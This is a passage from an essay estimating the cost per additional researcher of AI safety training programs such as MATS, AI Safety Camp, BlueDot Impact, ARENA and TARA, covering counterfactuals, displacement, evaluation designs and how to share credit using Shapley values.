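MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so the $40,800 excludes their time. But 95% of the mentors it surveyed in winter 2023–24 said that time for one more fellow would come out of their own projects. Fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them (the median was two). The average comes to 36 hours per fellow over the current 12-week program.

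One way to price those hours is by salary. Holton and Yagudin give base salaries of $200,000 to $300,000 for technical staff at private organizations, and total pay of up to $1 million including equity in OpenAI or Anthropic. For a 2,000-hour year, $250,000 is $125 an hour and $1 million is $500 an hour. The 36 hours probably exclude some time spent reading, planning and selecting applicants, so the table also shows a total of ten hours a week per fellow. The table uses the same assumption that 60% would have entered anyway.

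| Mentor time per fellow | Price per hour | Total cost per fellow | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | $40,800 | $204,000 |
| 36 hours | $125 | $45,300 | $226,500 |
| 36 hours | $500 | $58,800 | $294,000 |
| 120 hours | $125 | $55,800 | $279,000 |
| 120 hours | $500 | $100,800 | $504,000 |

Salaries may understate the cost of mentoring if good mentors' research is worth far more to the field than their pay. We can instead subtract the research that mentors give up. MATS needs five fellows for each additional researcher, so at 36 hours per fellow, mentors spend 180 hours, or 0.09 of a working year. If a mentor's hour is worth ten hours of an average researcher's, the weight that the Center for AI Safety gives professors, the field loses 0.9 research years and gains 3.6. At 120 hours per fellow, the loss rises to 3.0 research years, which leaves a net gain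 of less than 0.6 for $204,000, or about $357,000 per research year.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that mentoring produces nothing except future researchers. One MATS mentor said that a project on interpretability benchmarks was getting done only because of the program. At PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, most mentors in 2024 rated mentoring as more useful than their typical work. If they were right, the calculation should count their time as a benefit instead of a cost. But only about nine mentors gave feedback, and all of them had agreed to mentor. At MATS, many fewer mentors found that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to.

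Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have spent the winter mentoring for another program, in which case MATS took little time from their research. The other program loses their time instead and has to find someone else.

### Time given up by fellows and applicants

Fellows give up other work to attend. Someone who earns $150,000 a year as a software engineer loses about $36,000 in pay over 12 weeks and receives a $19,200 stipend. If the program's budget already includes the stipend, the estimate should add only the remaining $16,800, to avoid counting the stipend twice. For a cohort made up entirely of these engineers, the cost per additional researcher would be $288,000.

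A funder who cares only about safety research might ignore that lost software work, but should still compare what fellows did at MATS with any safety research they would have done that winter without the program.

Applicants' time is harder to price. Neel Nanda, a mentor in winter 2023–24, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small research problem. Thirty people then joined his month of remote training, and ten progressed to the main program. Most applications surely take less work, but if the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 spent an average of five hours each, the total was 11,000 hours, or 92 hours for each of the 120 offers. MATS says that applicants often find the selection problems fun and useful, so not all of this time is wasted.

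These hours belong in the average cost but mostly not in the marginal cost. If MATS offers a place to one more person who has already applied, nobody has to write another application. A new autumn cohort would require a new round of applications, so the hours spent on them would count toward its marginal cost.

### What a lower stipend buys

Stipends are one of the few costs that a program can change quickly. After the summer 2023 program, which paid $40 an hour, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have participated without a stipend. Among the others, the average was $21.79. MATS cut the stipend to $30, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni who answered, and reported that this let it support about 18 more participants than it could have at $40.

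That increase is close to what the stipend fund alone would allow. The $756,000 that paid for 63 fellows at the lower rate would have paid for 47 at the higher one, 16 fewer. But if a single budget had covered stipends plus $20,000 of housing and other costs per fellow, the cut would have made room for only seven more. A lower stipend therefore adds far more places when stipend funding limits the cohort than when one budget covers everything.

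MATS seems to have raised the rate again, since $19,200 for 12 weeks of 40 hours is $40 an hour. If the $40,800 includes a stipend of this size, cutting the rate to $30 an hour would now save $4,800 per fellow. Across a cohort of 120, the savings would pay for 16 more fellows.

A lower stipend could put off people whom the program particularly wants. MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. If 15% of a 63-person cohort had refused $30 an hour and MATS had replaced none of them, it would still have had about 54 fellows, compared with 45 at the old rate. So the cut looks good if fellows are roughly equally valuable. If a few fellows account for most of the program's impact, losing one of them could outweigh the benefit of the 18 extra places. People with well-paid jobs or families to support have the most reason to decline, and some of them are experienced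 researchers.

The alumni survey can't show how many such people there are, because anyone for whom $40 an hour was too little never joined the program. This survivorship bias is a bigger problem for deciding whether to raise the stipend than for deciding whether to cut it to $30, because people who needed between $30 and $40 did attend and could say so.

Hindsight is a problem for both decisions because alumni answered knowing how useful the program had been to them, whereas applicants have to decide before finding out. MATS acknowledges both problems.

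### Unit costs from other programs

Other programs rarely publish a cost per career change. Some publish a cost per participant and a count of outcomes, which readers can use to estimate a cost per outcome, but the outcomes range from becoming a researcher to finishing a course.

AI Safety Camp has the most complete estimate. The camp's organizers commissioned it from Arb Research, whose directors are alumni of the camp, though Holton did the investigation independently. Among 101 participants in the fourth to sixth camps, 21 had no AI publications beforehand and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21, or 7.9% of all 101 participants, also had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. Holton and Yagudin therefore assumed that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

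They applied this to proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. Across all combinations of budget and success rate, the cost per new researcher ranges from $6,000 to $60,000. The headline range is narrower, at $12,000 to $30,000, because it pairs the smaller budget with the lower success rate and the larger budget with the higher one. The assessment gives no evidence that spending more raises the success rate.

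A stricter reading of the survey gives much higher costs. Only 4 of 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for no one who didn't respond, the rate is 1.6%, and each new researcher costs $37,000 to $187,000.

BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course cost £440 per student and admitted 342 people, for a total of about £150,000. By early 2024, BlueDot Impact counted 123 alumni working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start of the course. Of the 105 who had joined the field since, 85 had already wanted a career in it when they applied. BlueDot Impact believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. The cost is about £1,200 per alumnus in the field, or £7,500 per additional person if all 20 joined because of the course. BlueDot Impact has since raised $71 million and added in-person programs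 and career grants, so its 2022 costs are a poor guide to what it spends now.

ARENA, an in-person course in technical skills for AI safety, pays for participants' travel and accommodation but gives them no stipend. Four of the 33 participants in its fourth program, in 2024, moved straight into AI safety roles. ARENA's report doesn't include a total cost, but a commenter cited a public grant of £245,895 for the program, or about £61,000 per immediate placement. Another 24 participants were pursuing safety roles more actively afterwards, and if all of them eventually succeeded, the cost per placement would fall to about £8,800.

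The cheapest program is the least connected to careers. According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, the first run of this 14-week part-time course cost A$899 per participant, and 90% of participants finished it. The organizers were volunteers or were paid from other grants. One of them wrote that the first run might be more than 20 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, while the model is still 5 to 15 times cheaper. That implies a full cost, including organizers' pay, of at least 1.3 to 4 times the published figure.

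TARA did ask participants about a counterfactual, but only whether they would have finished the curriculum on their own. On average, they put the chance at 41.8%. TARA also reports that 15 of the 19 graduates became more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, but this doesn't show that they entered the field.

| Program | Cohort | What counts as success | Cost per success | Net of the counterfactual? |
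|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Camps 4–6, with later proposed budgets | Becoming a researcher | $12,000–30,000 | Yes, in the assessors' judgment |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022, followed up in 2024 | Working roughly full time on AI safety | £1,200 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022, followed up in 2024 | The same, for people with no earlier plans to enter the field | £7,500 | Yes, in the staff's judgment |
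| ARENA | 2024 | Moving straight into a safety role | £61,000 | No |
| TARA | First cohort | Finishing the course | A$1,000 | No |

Only the AI Safety Camp row is a published cost per researcher. The other figures are published costs divided by published outcomes. The table does not rank the programs. ARENA looks expensive partly because its count stops almost as soon as the course ends, while BlueDot Impact's alumni had about two years to find jobs. AI Safety Camp's researchers needed only one later publication to be counted, so some may have done little research since.

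Other programs claim to be cost-effective without giving a figure that could go in the table. Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and found the bootcamp the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. ML4Good later said that Thomas-Walters's audit prompted it to publish its impact assessment, including a full cost per outcome.

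Kairos says its programs have a low marginal cost per participant and has identified around 80 people who went on to full-time roles. It has also raised $50 million, but that money is for future work, so dividing it by 80 would not give the cost per person.

Coefficient Giving estimates that a set of grants to career programs, which were not specific to AI safety, will produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. It calls its figures early and uncertain. For MATS to match that return at $204,000 per additional researcher, each additional researcher would have to be worth about $1.1 billion to society.

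## How many participants would have entered the field anyway

In the previous section's example, MATS paid from $51,000 to $408,000 per additional researcher, depending only on what share of fellows would have entered AI safety without it. This share is hardest to estimate for selective programs, because the traits that get someone admitted also make them likely to enter the field on their own.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program with 100 places. Two hundred of them are already committed to AI safety and have an 80% chance of entering the field unaided. The other 800 have a 10% chance. The program raises anyone's chance by 10 percentage points. If it admits people at random, about 34% of participants will enter the field. If it gives 80 of the places to committed applicants, about 76% will. In both cases, the program adds about 10 researchers who would not otherwise have entered the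 field, even though the second percentage is more than twice the first.

Real programs are very selective. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the acceptance rates of many research fellowships below 3%, compared with about 5% at MATS. Żurek points out that a fellowship whose participants care less about AI safety will probably lose more of them afterward, but has more room to change what they do. Thomas-Walters similarly argued that the MATS alumni who would have attended without a stipend are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, because they are so motivated.

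### Speed-ups and better work

The basic formula counts only people who would not otherwise have entered the field. A program can also help someone enter sooner, or improve the work of someone who would have entered at the same time anyway. All three effects shrink if the trained person displaces somebody else.

The research discount rate determines how much a speed-up is worth. If a career that starts now has a value of W, the same career starting *s* years later has a value of 0.8ˢ × W at a 20% discount. Bringing it forward by *s* years therefore gains

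(1 − 0.8ˢ) × W

| Speed-up | Share of the career's value gained | Speed-ups worth as much as one additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 20% | 5 |
| 2 years | 36% | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 59% | 1.7 |

In 2018, 80,000 Hours said that it most often modeled its effect on a career as a speed-up of 0.5 to 4 years, and that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. At a 20% annual discount rate, a speed-up of 0.5 to 4 years corresponds to 11% to 59% of a career's impact, and 30% corresponds to about 1.6 years. The two statements are consistent, although 80,000 Hours was describing careers in general and did not mention this discount rate.

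When most participants would have entered the field anyway, speeding up their careers can matter as much as bringing in new people. In the MATS example, a one-year speed-up for the 60 fellows who would have entered without the program is worth 12 whole careers. A two-year speed-up is worth nearly 22, which is more than the 20 additional researchers contribute.

These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year, a one-year speed-up is worth only 5% of a career. But if human safety research stopped mattering in five years, the first year would make up 30% of the value of a career starting now, at the same 20% rate. People who expect AI to advance quickly therefore have good reason to care about speed-ups.

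Kidd says MATS emphasizes acceleration because training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the knowledge passes through apprenticeship with a small number of mentors. He thinks MATS should be compared with a junior researcher who applies for funding, moves to a research hub and hopes that a mentor answers their emails. That person might enter the field late or give up, so the program's effect would combine earlier entry with a higher chance of entry. For example, if a two-year delay reduced the career's value to 64% and the chance of giving up were 20%, the expected value without MATS would be 0.8 × 0.64, or 51% of the value with it. The program would add the other 49%, even though a survey would probably classify this person as someone who would have entered anyway.

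Better work is the hardest of these effects to measure. Making someone 10% more productive for their whole career is worth about as much as a six-month speed-up, but it wouldn't show in their job title. Kidd reports that fellows who had already done safety research generally thought MATS was much better than their alternatives, or crucial for finding collaborators or co-founders. Those fellows had already entered the field, so any benefit to them must have come from better or faster work.

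### Displacement and the size of the field

If an organization has one research post and hires a program's graduate for it, the field gains only the difference between that graduate and the next candidate. The gain is a tenth of a career if the next candidate would have done 90% as much good. If all 20 additional researchers in the MATS example took posts like this, together they would add the equivalent of two researchers, at about $2 million each instead of $204,000.

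The next candidate may find another safety post and push out someone else. If the number of posts is fixed, this continues until someone is left without one, and the field gains only the difference between the graduate's work and the work that last person would have done. Displacement also reduces the gain from getting people into the field sooner, because someone who takes one of these posts two years early adds two years of their own work but removes two years of another person's.

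It therefore matters how fast the number of jobs is growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Technical research grew more slowly, from 300 to 600, or about 26% a year. The total is probably too low, since readers pointed out organizations that the analysis had missed. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000.

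At 40% annual growth, a field of 1,100 people adds 440 posts in a year and a field of 4,000 adds 1,600. If 10% of people also leave, there are between about 550 and 2,000 openings. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Some won't need a job right away because they will return to a degree or start another fellowship, but other people will be applying too. Displacement must be common if there are only about 550 openings, while 2,000 would be nearly enough for everyone.

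MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, mostly about technical work. Their organizations could not absorb all the available talented junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Some larger organizations had the capacity to grow but faced internal headcount limits. Interviewees also expected AI automation to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

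This is good evidence that junior researchers compete for scarce posts, but it doesn't show that the next candidate is usually just as good. Organizations short of supervisors look for people who can work independently, and they might leave a post empty if nobody qualifies. A program that trains someone to that standard adds a researcher the field would otherwise lack, or at least gets the post filled sooner. The interviews also suggest that employers trust references from researchers they know more than credentials or publications. A fellowship can therefore benefit the field by helping an employer find the better of two candidates. But the field gains nothing if the fellowship only helps a fellow with a well-known mentor beat an equally good applicant who has no such reference.

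Employers could help settle this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. The only organization she found that had come close to answering this was 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting cases where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Even these cases show only that the candidate would not have gotten the job without help, not how good the alternative hire would have been.

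The number of posts is not fixed if trained people create new ones. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows pair up to found five organizations, and each organization hires 14 people. That would create 70 posts, enough for all the remaining fellows who stay in the field in the MATS example. This helps only if the organizations attract new money, or use existing money better than its previous recipients did. If the same few funders pay for them by giving less to others, the new posts would only replace posts elsewhere. New organizations also need supervisors, so the most valuable graduates may be those who can eventually supervise others.

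### The extra participant

After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS described the rejected applicants it would have admitted with more funding as generally quite talented. Mentors had wanted more fellows than MATS could fund. An extra place would therefore have gone to someone whose research would probably have been nearly as good as the last admitted fellow's.

That is encouraging about the value of the extra fellow's work, but it doesn't show how much of that work would have happened anyway. At the previous section's cost and placement share, an additional researcher costs $408,000 if 70% of the people given extra places would have entered the field after a rejection, but $81,600 if 30% would have.

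Kidd believes that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. He has written that the best option for many rejected applicants in AI safety may be to apply for a computer science PhD or build skills at an ordinary technology company. Some of them will return to AI safety later. If future work is discounted at 20% a year, an extra place that let someone enter the field now, rather than after a five-year PhD in another subject, would add 67% of the value of a career.

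Rejected applicants may also need less help than a full place in a program. Żurek suggests that programs list similar fellowships in their rejection emails, tell applicants when they met the standard but there was no room, and let people who narrowly missed a place at one program go straight to the interview stage at another. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. If a referral raised each person's chance of entering the field by five percentage points, referring all of them would produce about three additional researchers at almost no cost. It would cost about $600,000 to produce three by adding places, if each place raised a person's chance by 20 percentage points.

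The five points are invented. A referral could also displace another applicant at the second program, but Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so some referred applicants could fill places that would otherwise stay empty.

### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

The cheapest method is to ask participants. MATS asked fellows how they would otherwise have spent a single winter, and a program could ask about careers in the same way. Participants can misjudge their alternatives in either direction, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Small cohorts add further uncertainty. If 60% of 63 fellows say they would have entered anyway, the 95% margin of error for similar cohorts is about 12 percentage points. In the MATS example, that means a cost of $128,000 to $510,000 per additional researcher, even if every answer is correct.

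A program could improve on this by asking all applicants, before making any decisions, what they will do if rejected. It could then compare the rejected applicants' answers with what they did. Some applicants would probably exaggerate how much they need the program, but the comparison would at least show by how much.

Comparing participants with rejected applicants relies on what people did rather than on opinions, but the two groups differed before the program began. In the example at the start of this section, 76% of the more selective version's participants enter the field, compared with 19% of the people it rejected. That gap is 57 percentage points, while the true effect is 10, and collecting more data would not remove the bias. Matching participants with rejected applicants of similar education and experience would reduce it, but only for traits that the program recorded, and commitment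 is hard to record. If rejected applicants join a substitute program, the estimate is biased downward, because the comparison then measures the difference between the two programs. The number of participants also limits the study's precision, even when there are many rejected applicants. With 120 fellows and 2,000 rejected applicants, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 13 points or more.

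Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff removes much of the selection bias. The full version of this comparison is a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers plot outcomes against application scores and look for a jump at the cutoff. Thomas-Walters recommends this design for AI safety programs, with full-time safety work after 18 months as the main outcome. Programs already have the scores and could find most outcomes in public profiles, but they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

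The method requires applicants just above and just below the cutoff to be about equally promising, which seems likely. In most cohorts that MATS analyzed, information from applications explained about a quarter or less of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but not how well they did. These results cover only people who were admitted, so applications may still separate strong candidates from weak ones in the full pool, but how applicants rank near the cutoff must be partly luck.

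Sample size is a serious problem. With 60 people just above the cutoff and 60 just below, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point effect but would usually miss a 10-point one, so finding no effect would not show that the programs don't work. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point effect, they would need nearly 400 people in each group, and the full design usually needs several times as many. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data.

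The cutoff must also determine who is admitted. At MATS, each research stream ranks its own applicants and mentors have the final say, so there are many small cutoffs, and some decisions rest on impressions that aren't recorded in any score. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found a related problem at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where administrators could depart from the reviewers' ranking. They warn that regression discontinuity does not fit many science-funding programs.

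If a program chose among near-equal applicants by lottery, only chance would separate those admitted from those rejected. But a program that admitted 40 of 80 such applicants could reliably detect only an effect of about 30 percentage points or more, and it would need ten cohorts of that size to detect an effect of 10 points. Rejected applicants might still attend other programs or be harder to trace.

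Kidd objects to a lottery at MATS because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, a slightly weaker cohort could waste the best mentors' time, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also gives reasons in favor, including that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could fix this cheaply. The concern about weaker fellows matters less if the lottery is limited to applicants whom mentors cannot tell apart, since a mentor with one place and two equally good finalists loses nothing by tossing a coin. The delay is a better objection, and it is also a good reason to start with past applicants, whose results have already appeared.

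There appears to be no cutoff study or lottery for any AI safety program. Thomas-Walters found none among the 17 programs she audited, and ML4Good has said only that it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort. The closest example she found in effective altruism was a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared changes among people who attended the movement's conferences with changes among people who did not.

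Cutoff comparisons and lotteries among near equals estimate a program's effect on people near the cutoff, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to add places. But they provide little evidence about the effect on the strongest participants, who were never close to rejection. If three people account for most of a cohort's value, even a perfect cutoff study could miss most of the program's effect.

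### Fellowship studies from other sciences

Economists have made such comparisons for research fellowships in other fields. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000, successful and unsuccessful. Using the cutoff, they estimated that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

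One extra publication was a 20% increase, so recipients would have published about five without the grant. An impact report that counted all their work would have found about six publications each and overstated the grant's effect sixfold. Jacob and Lefgren got about the same estimate from an ordinary regression on the applicants as from the cutoff. This is encouraging for AI safety programs that are too small for a cutoff study, although a regression would work less well for them if it left out applicants' commitment to the field.

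For careers, the closest comparison is the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, which gives students three years of support. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) compared winners from 1995 to 2005 with students who received an honorable mention, which brings recognition but no money. They matched the groups on characteristics before the award and followed 3,678 people up to their first job after graduate school. The fellowship raised the chance of completing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking an academic research position by 4.3 points.

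These effects are small for an expensive award. A full fellowship was worth $138,000 in 2021, so with an effect of 4.3 percentage points, it would cost about $3.2 million per additional academic researcher. The cost to society is lower, because universities would have paid most of the runners-up through research and teaching jobs. The fellowship also increased publications and citations, which this figure leaves out. An honorable mention may help a student's career too, in which case the study understates the effect of winning.

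The fellowship had a smaller effect on top performers' research output, but it still increased their citations. This gives some support to the view that programs make more difference to people who only just get in, but it doesn't show whose improvement is worth more.

*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) also found modest effects. NIH postdoctoral fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

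A short program can apparently do much more than this. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. They compared participants with applicants who had similar records and passed the first screening but did not get a place. Participants were twice as likely to go into research. But this was during the Vietnam War, when doctors could serve at the NIH instead of in the military. Some applicants presumably had little interest in research beforehand, so the program had more room to change their careers.

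These results give very different answers when applied to MATS. If an extra place raised the chance of a safety career by 4.3 percentage points, as the graduate fellowship did for academic research, an additional researcher would cost about $950,000. If it doubled the chance, from 40% to 80%, the cost would be $102,000. The effect of MATS probably lies somewhere in between. Most runners-up for the graduate fellowship still had a university and an adviser, whereas a rejected MATS applicant may have neither a mentor nor a safety job. But MATS applicants are already trying to enter AI safety, and few are applying to avoid a war, so a place may not double their chance of a safety career.

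## When several programs claim the same person

A cutoff study measures one program while the others keep running, so even a perfect study of every program would not show how many researchers they had produced together. Suppose a researcher takes an introductory course, joins a part-time project program the next year, and then wins a fellowship. Her places in the three programs cost $10,000, $30,000 and $40,000, including each program's spending on people who went no further. If each program reports one researcher at its own cost, a funder who adds up the reports will count three researchers at about $27,000 each, when the programs together spent $80,000 to produce one.

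In the comments under Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, one alumnus described leaving a job to join the camp, taking an alignment course at the same time, and then going on to MATS. All three programs could count this person as a success. The largest set of alumni records, which *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* credits to Chris Clay, covers 647 people from nine fellowships. About a fifth of them (139) had done at least one other fellowship. The overlap with introductory courses is presumably larger, because so many people take them.

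### Complements and substitutes

Suppose first that the researcher needed all three programs. Without the course, she would not have understood the problems. Without the project program, she would have had no work to show the fellowship, and without the fellowship, nobody would have hired her. If any one of the programs had not existed, the field would have one fewer researcher, so each program has a counterfactual impact of one.

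All three claims are correct, but adding them together is a mistake. Each program is comparing the actual world with one in which only that program is missing. To measure their combined effect, a funder has to compare the actual world with one in which none of the programs exists, and that difference is one researcher.

Now suppose she still needed the course, but either of the later programs would have been enough to get her into the field. The course again has a counterfactual impact of one. The project program and the fellowship each have an impact of zero, because without either one she would still have entered the field through the other. The total is now one, which happens to be right. But if a funder closed both programs that scored zero, the field would lose the researcher.

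Programs are complements if each adds more when the others exist, and substitutes if each adds less. Adding up the programs' counterfactual impacts overstates their joint impact if they are complements and understates it if they are substitutes. For example, if any one of the three programs would have been enough on its own, each would have a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they produced a researcher.

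Programs at different career stages tend to complement each other. Holton, who assessed AI Safety Camp, sees MATS as a next step for many of the camp's participants. He therefore agrees that nobody can cleanly compare the two programs' costs per researcher. A camp that costs $12,000 per researcher may depend on a fellowship that costs many times more.

Programs at the same stage are more often substitutes, as with the MATS fellow who would otherwise have joined the Astra Fellowship. If the two programs were equally good, MATS had no counterfactual impact on that fellow's career. But the fellow left a place at Astra for somebody else. If the next applicant took it and entered the field as a result, MATS's counterfactual impact was to add that applicant to the field, and a survey of MATS alumni would not include them.

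### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds when it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

Three programs can be ordered in six ways. For each order, the table shows which program completes the set the researcher needs and so gets the credit.

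| Order of joining | If she needed all three | If she needed the course and either later program |
|---|---|---|
| Course, project, fellowship | Fellowship | Project |
| Course, fellowship, project | Project | Fellowship |
| Project, course, fellowship | Fellowship | Course |
| Project, fellowship, course | Course | Course |
| Fellowship, course, project | Project | Course |
| Fellowship, project, course | Course | Course |

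If she needed all three programs, each gets the credit in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If she needed the course and at least one of the two later programs, the course gets the credit in four orders and each later program in one, so the course has a value of 2/3 and the later programs have 1/6 each.

The orders have nothing to do with the sequence in which she attended. "Fellowship, course, project" only means asking what the fellowship would achieve alone, then what the course would add to it, and then what the project program would add to both. The general formula for program *i* is

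φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of programs, S is any group of the other programs, *s* is the number of programs in S, and v is the result a group achieves. The sum covers every group S, including the empty one. When either later program is enough, the fellowship adds something only to the group that contains just the course. The formula then gives 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, as in the table.

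Shapley values always add up to the joint result. Two programs that add the same amount to every group get equal values, and a program that adds nothing to any group gets zero. Values also add across outcomes, so a program can work out its share of the credit for each alumnus separately and sum the shares. No other rule for dividing credit has all four properties.

A simpler rule would divide the credit for each researcher equally among the programs she attended. The shares would still add up to one, and they would match the Shapley values if she needed all three programs. If either later program would have been enough, equal division still gives each program a third. That halves the share of the course, the only program she could not do without, and doubles the shares of the other two. Equal division also rewards mere attendance. If she had also spent a weekend at a hackathon that made no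 difference to her, the hackathon would take a quarter of the credit from the other programs, even though its Shapley value would be zero.

Dividing each program's counterfactual impact by the number of programs also fails. When either of the two later programs would have been enough, the course gets 1/3 of the credit for the researcher and the later programs get none, leaving two thirds unassigned.

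The Shapley value also has a problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as a contributor. Three necessary programs each get a third of the credit, but only a quarter if the researcher is counted as a necessary contributor too. If the organizations behind the course and the project program merge, their combined share falls from two thirds to a half, because they now count as one of two contributors. A program could likewise raise its share by splitting in two, even though the split would help no one. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay that defends the Shapley value, concedes in a footnote that the answer depends on choices such as whether to credit groups or individuals.

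### The dispute over which number to use

People in effective altruism have argued about shared credit since at least 2018, when one writer warned about triple counting donations. If four charities each spend $500 to persuade the same person to give $1,000, each can report a return of two to one, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The proposed remedies were for organizations to publish their data and methods, agree on a consistent way of counting, and let independent evaluators check the results.

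80,000 Hours replied that such claims would seldom add up to much more than 100%. It argued that organizations seldom claim full credit for a result, and that if one organization had not existed, another would often have done something similar. 80,000 Hours itself usually modeled its effect as a speed-up and rarely claimed more than 30% of a career change.

Modest claims do make the problem smaller, but 100% is the wrong limit if the person might have entered the field with no help at all. Here are some invented chances that our researcher enters the field, depending on which programs exist:

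| Programs that exist | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Course only | 20% |
| Project program only | 15% |
| Fellowship only | 30% |
| Course and project program | 40% |
| Course and fellowship | 70% |
| Project program and fellowship | 50% |
| All three | 90% |

Together, the programs raise her chance by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. Closing only the course would lower it by 40 points, closing only the project program by 20, and closing only the fellowship by 50. If each program claimed the drop its closure would cause, the claims would add up to 110 points, over a third more than the programs achieved together. The Shapley values are 27.5 points for the course, 15 for the project program and 37.5 for the fellowship, which add up to 80. Based on its own counterfactual impact, the fellowship would report a cost of $80,000 per additional researcher and the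 course would report $25,000, while the whole sequence costs $100,000.

The 2019 case for the Shapley value was mainly about coordination. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can pay for one project together, which does 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project that does 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project, both will prefer it, because each counts all 15 units as their own impact when the project needs both donors. Together they would then do 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 units for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who followed it would choose the separate projects.

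The objection is that this advice fails if one donor has already paid. The second donor can then do 15 units of good by completing the shared project or 10 by starting another, so half of 15 is irrelevant to the choice. A funder deciding whether to close one program is in the same position if the other programs will continue regardless. The funder needs to know the program's counterfactual impact, which is what would be lost without it.

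Suppose the invented researcher needed all three programs, which cost $80,000 in total, and that a funder would pay up to $100,000 for a researcher like her. The sequence is worth funding, but the fellowship's third of the credit is worth only about $33,000, less than its $40,000 cost. A funder that closed the fellowship for that reason would save $40,000 but lose a researcher it valued at $100,000.

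Counterfactual impact avoids that mistake but can lead to another. If the funder would pay only $70,000 for a researcher, each program still looks worth keeping when evaluated alone, because closing it would save at most $40,000. But closing all three would save $80,000, so the funder would be better off without any of them.

Defenders of the Shapley value answer that money somebody has already committed should be treated as fixed. That leaves one contributor, whose Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that large funders are rarely in that position, because other donors watch what they do and adjust their own giving. Even a large funder that seems to decide last influences the next round. This seems right for a funder the size of Coefficient Giving, but it is much less true of someone with $20,000 to give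 to a program that has already announced its next cohort.

The same essay calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate, and one commenter disputed it with an example. Three groups can each try to solve a problem, with an independent 50% chance of success. Success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is

one group: 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2

two groups: 0.75 × 8 − 4 = 2

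three groups: 0.875 × 8 − 6 = 1

With three groups, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Because that is positive, each might go ahead, even though the third attempt makes the total worse. Counterfactual impact shows this correctly, since the third group adds 1 in expected benefit and costs 2. The commenter proposed that the groups agree among themselves who should try. Another commenter replied that the groups should compare their Shapley value with what else they could do with the money. That is fair, but the comparison would favor stopping only if they had a good alternative.

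Economists also disagree about how to divide credit. Weitze (2025) argues in *Causal Attribution Bounds* that no single division is correct when two causes produce an effect together. For example, a course may lead someone to apply for a fellowship that then gets them a job, and both programs can reasonably claim credit for the job. Under Weitze's rule, each cause must get credit for the effect it produced individually, but the joint effect can be split in any way. The Shapley value is one of many permissible splits.

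He therefore recommends reporting the smallest and largest share of credit that each cause could get. If a course and a fellowship were both necessary and neither would have achieved anything alone, each could get anywhere from none to all of the credit for the researcher. This range is unhelpfully wide, but it accurately shows that the facts do not determine how to divide the credit. If the two programs had worked independently, the range would shrink to a single number.

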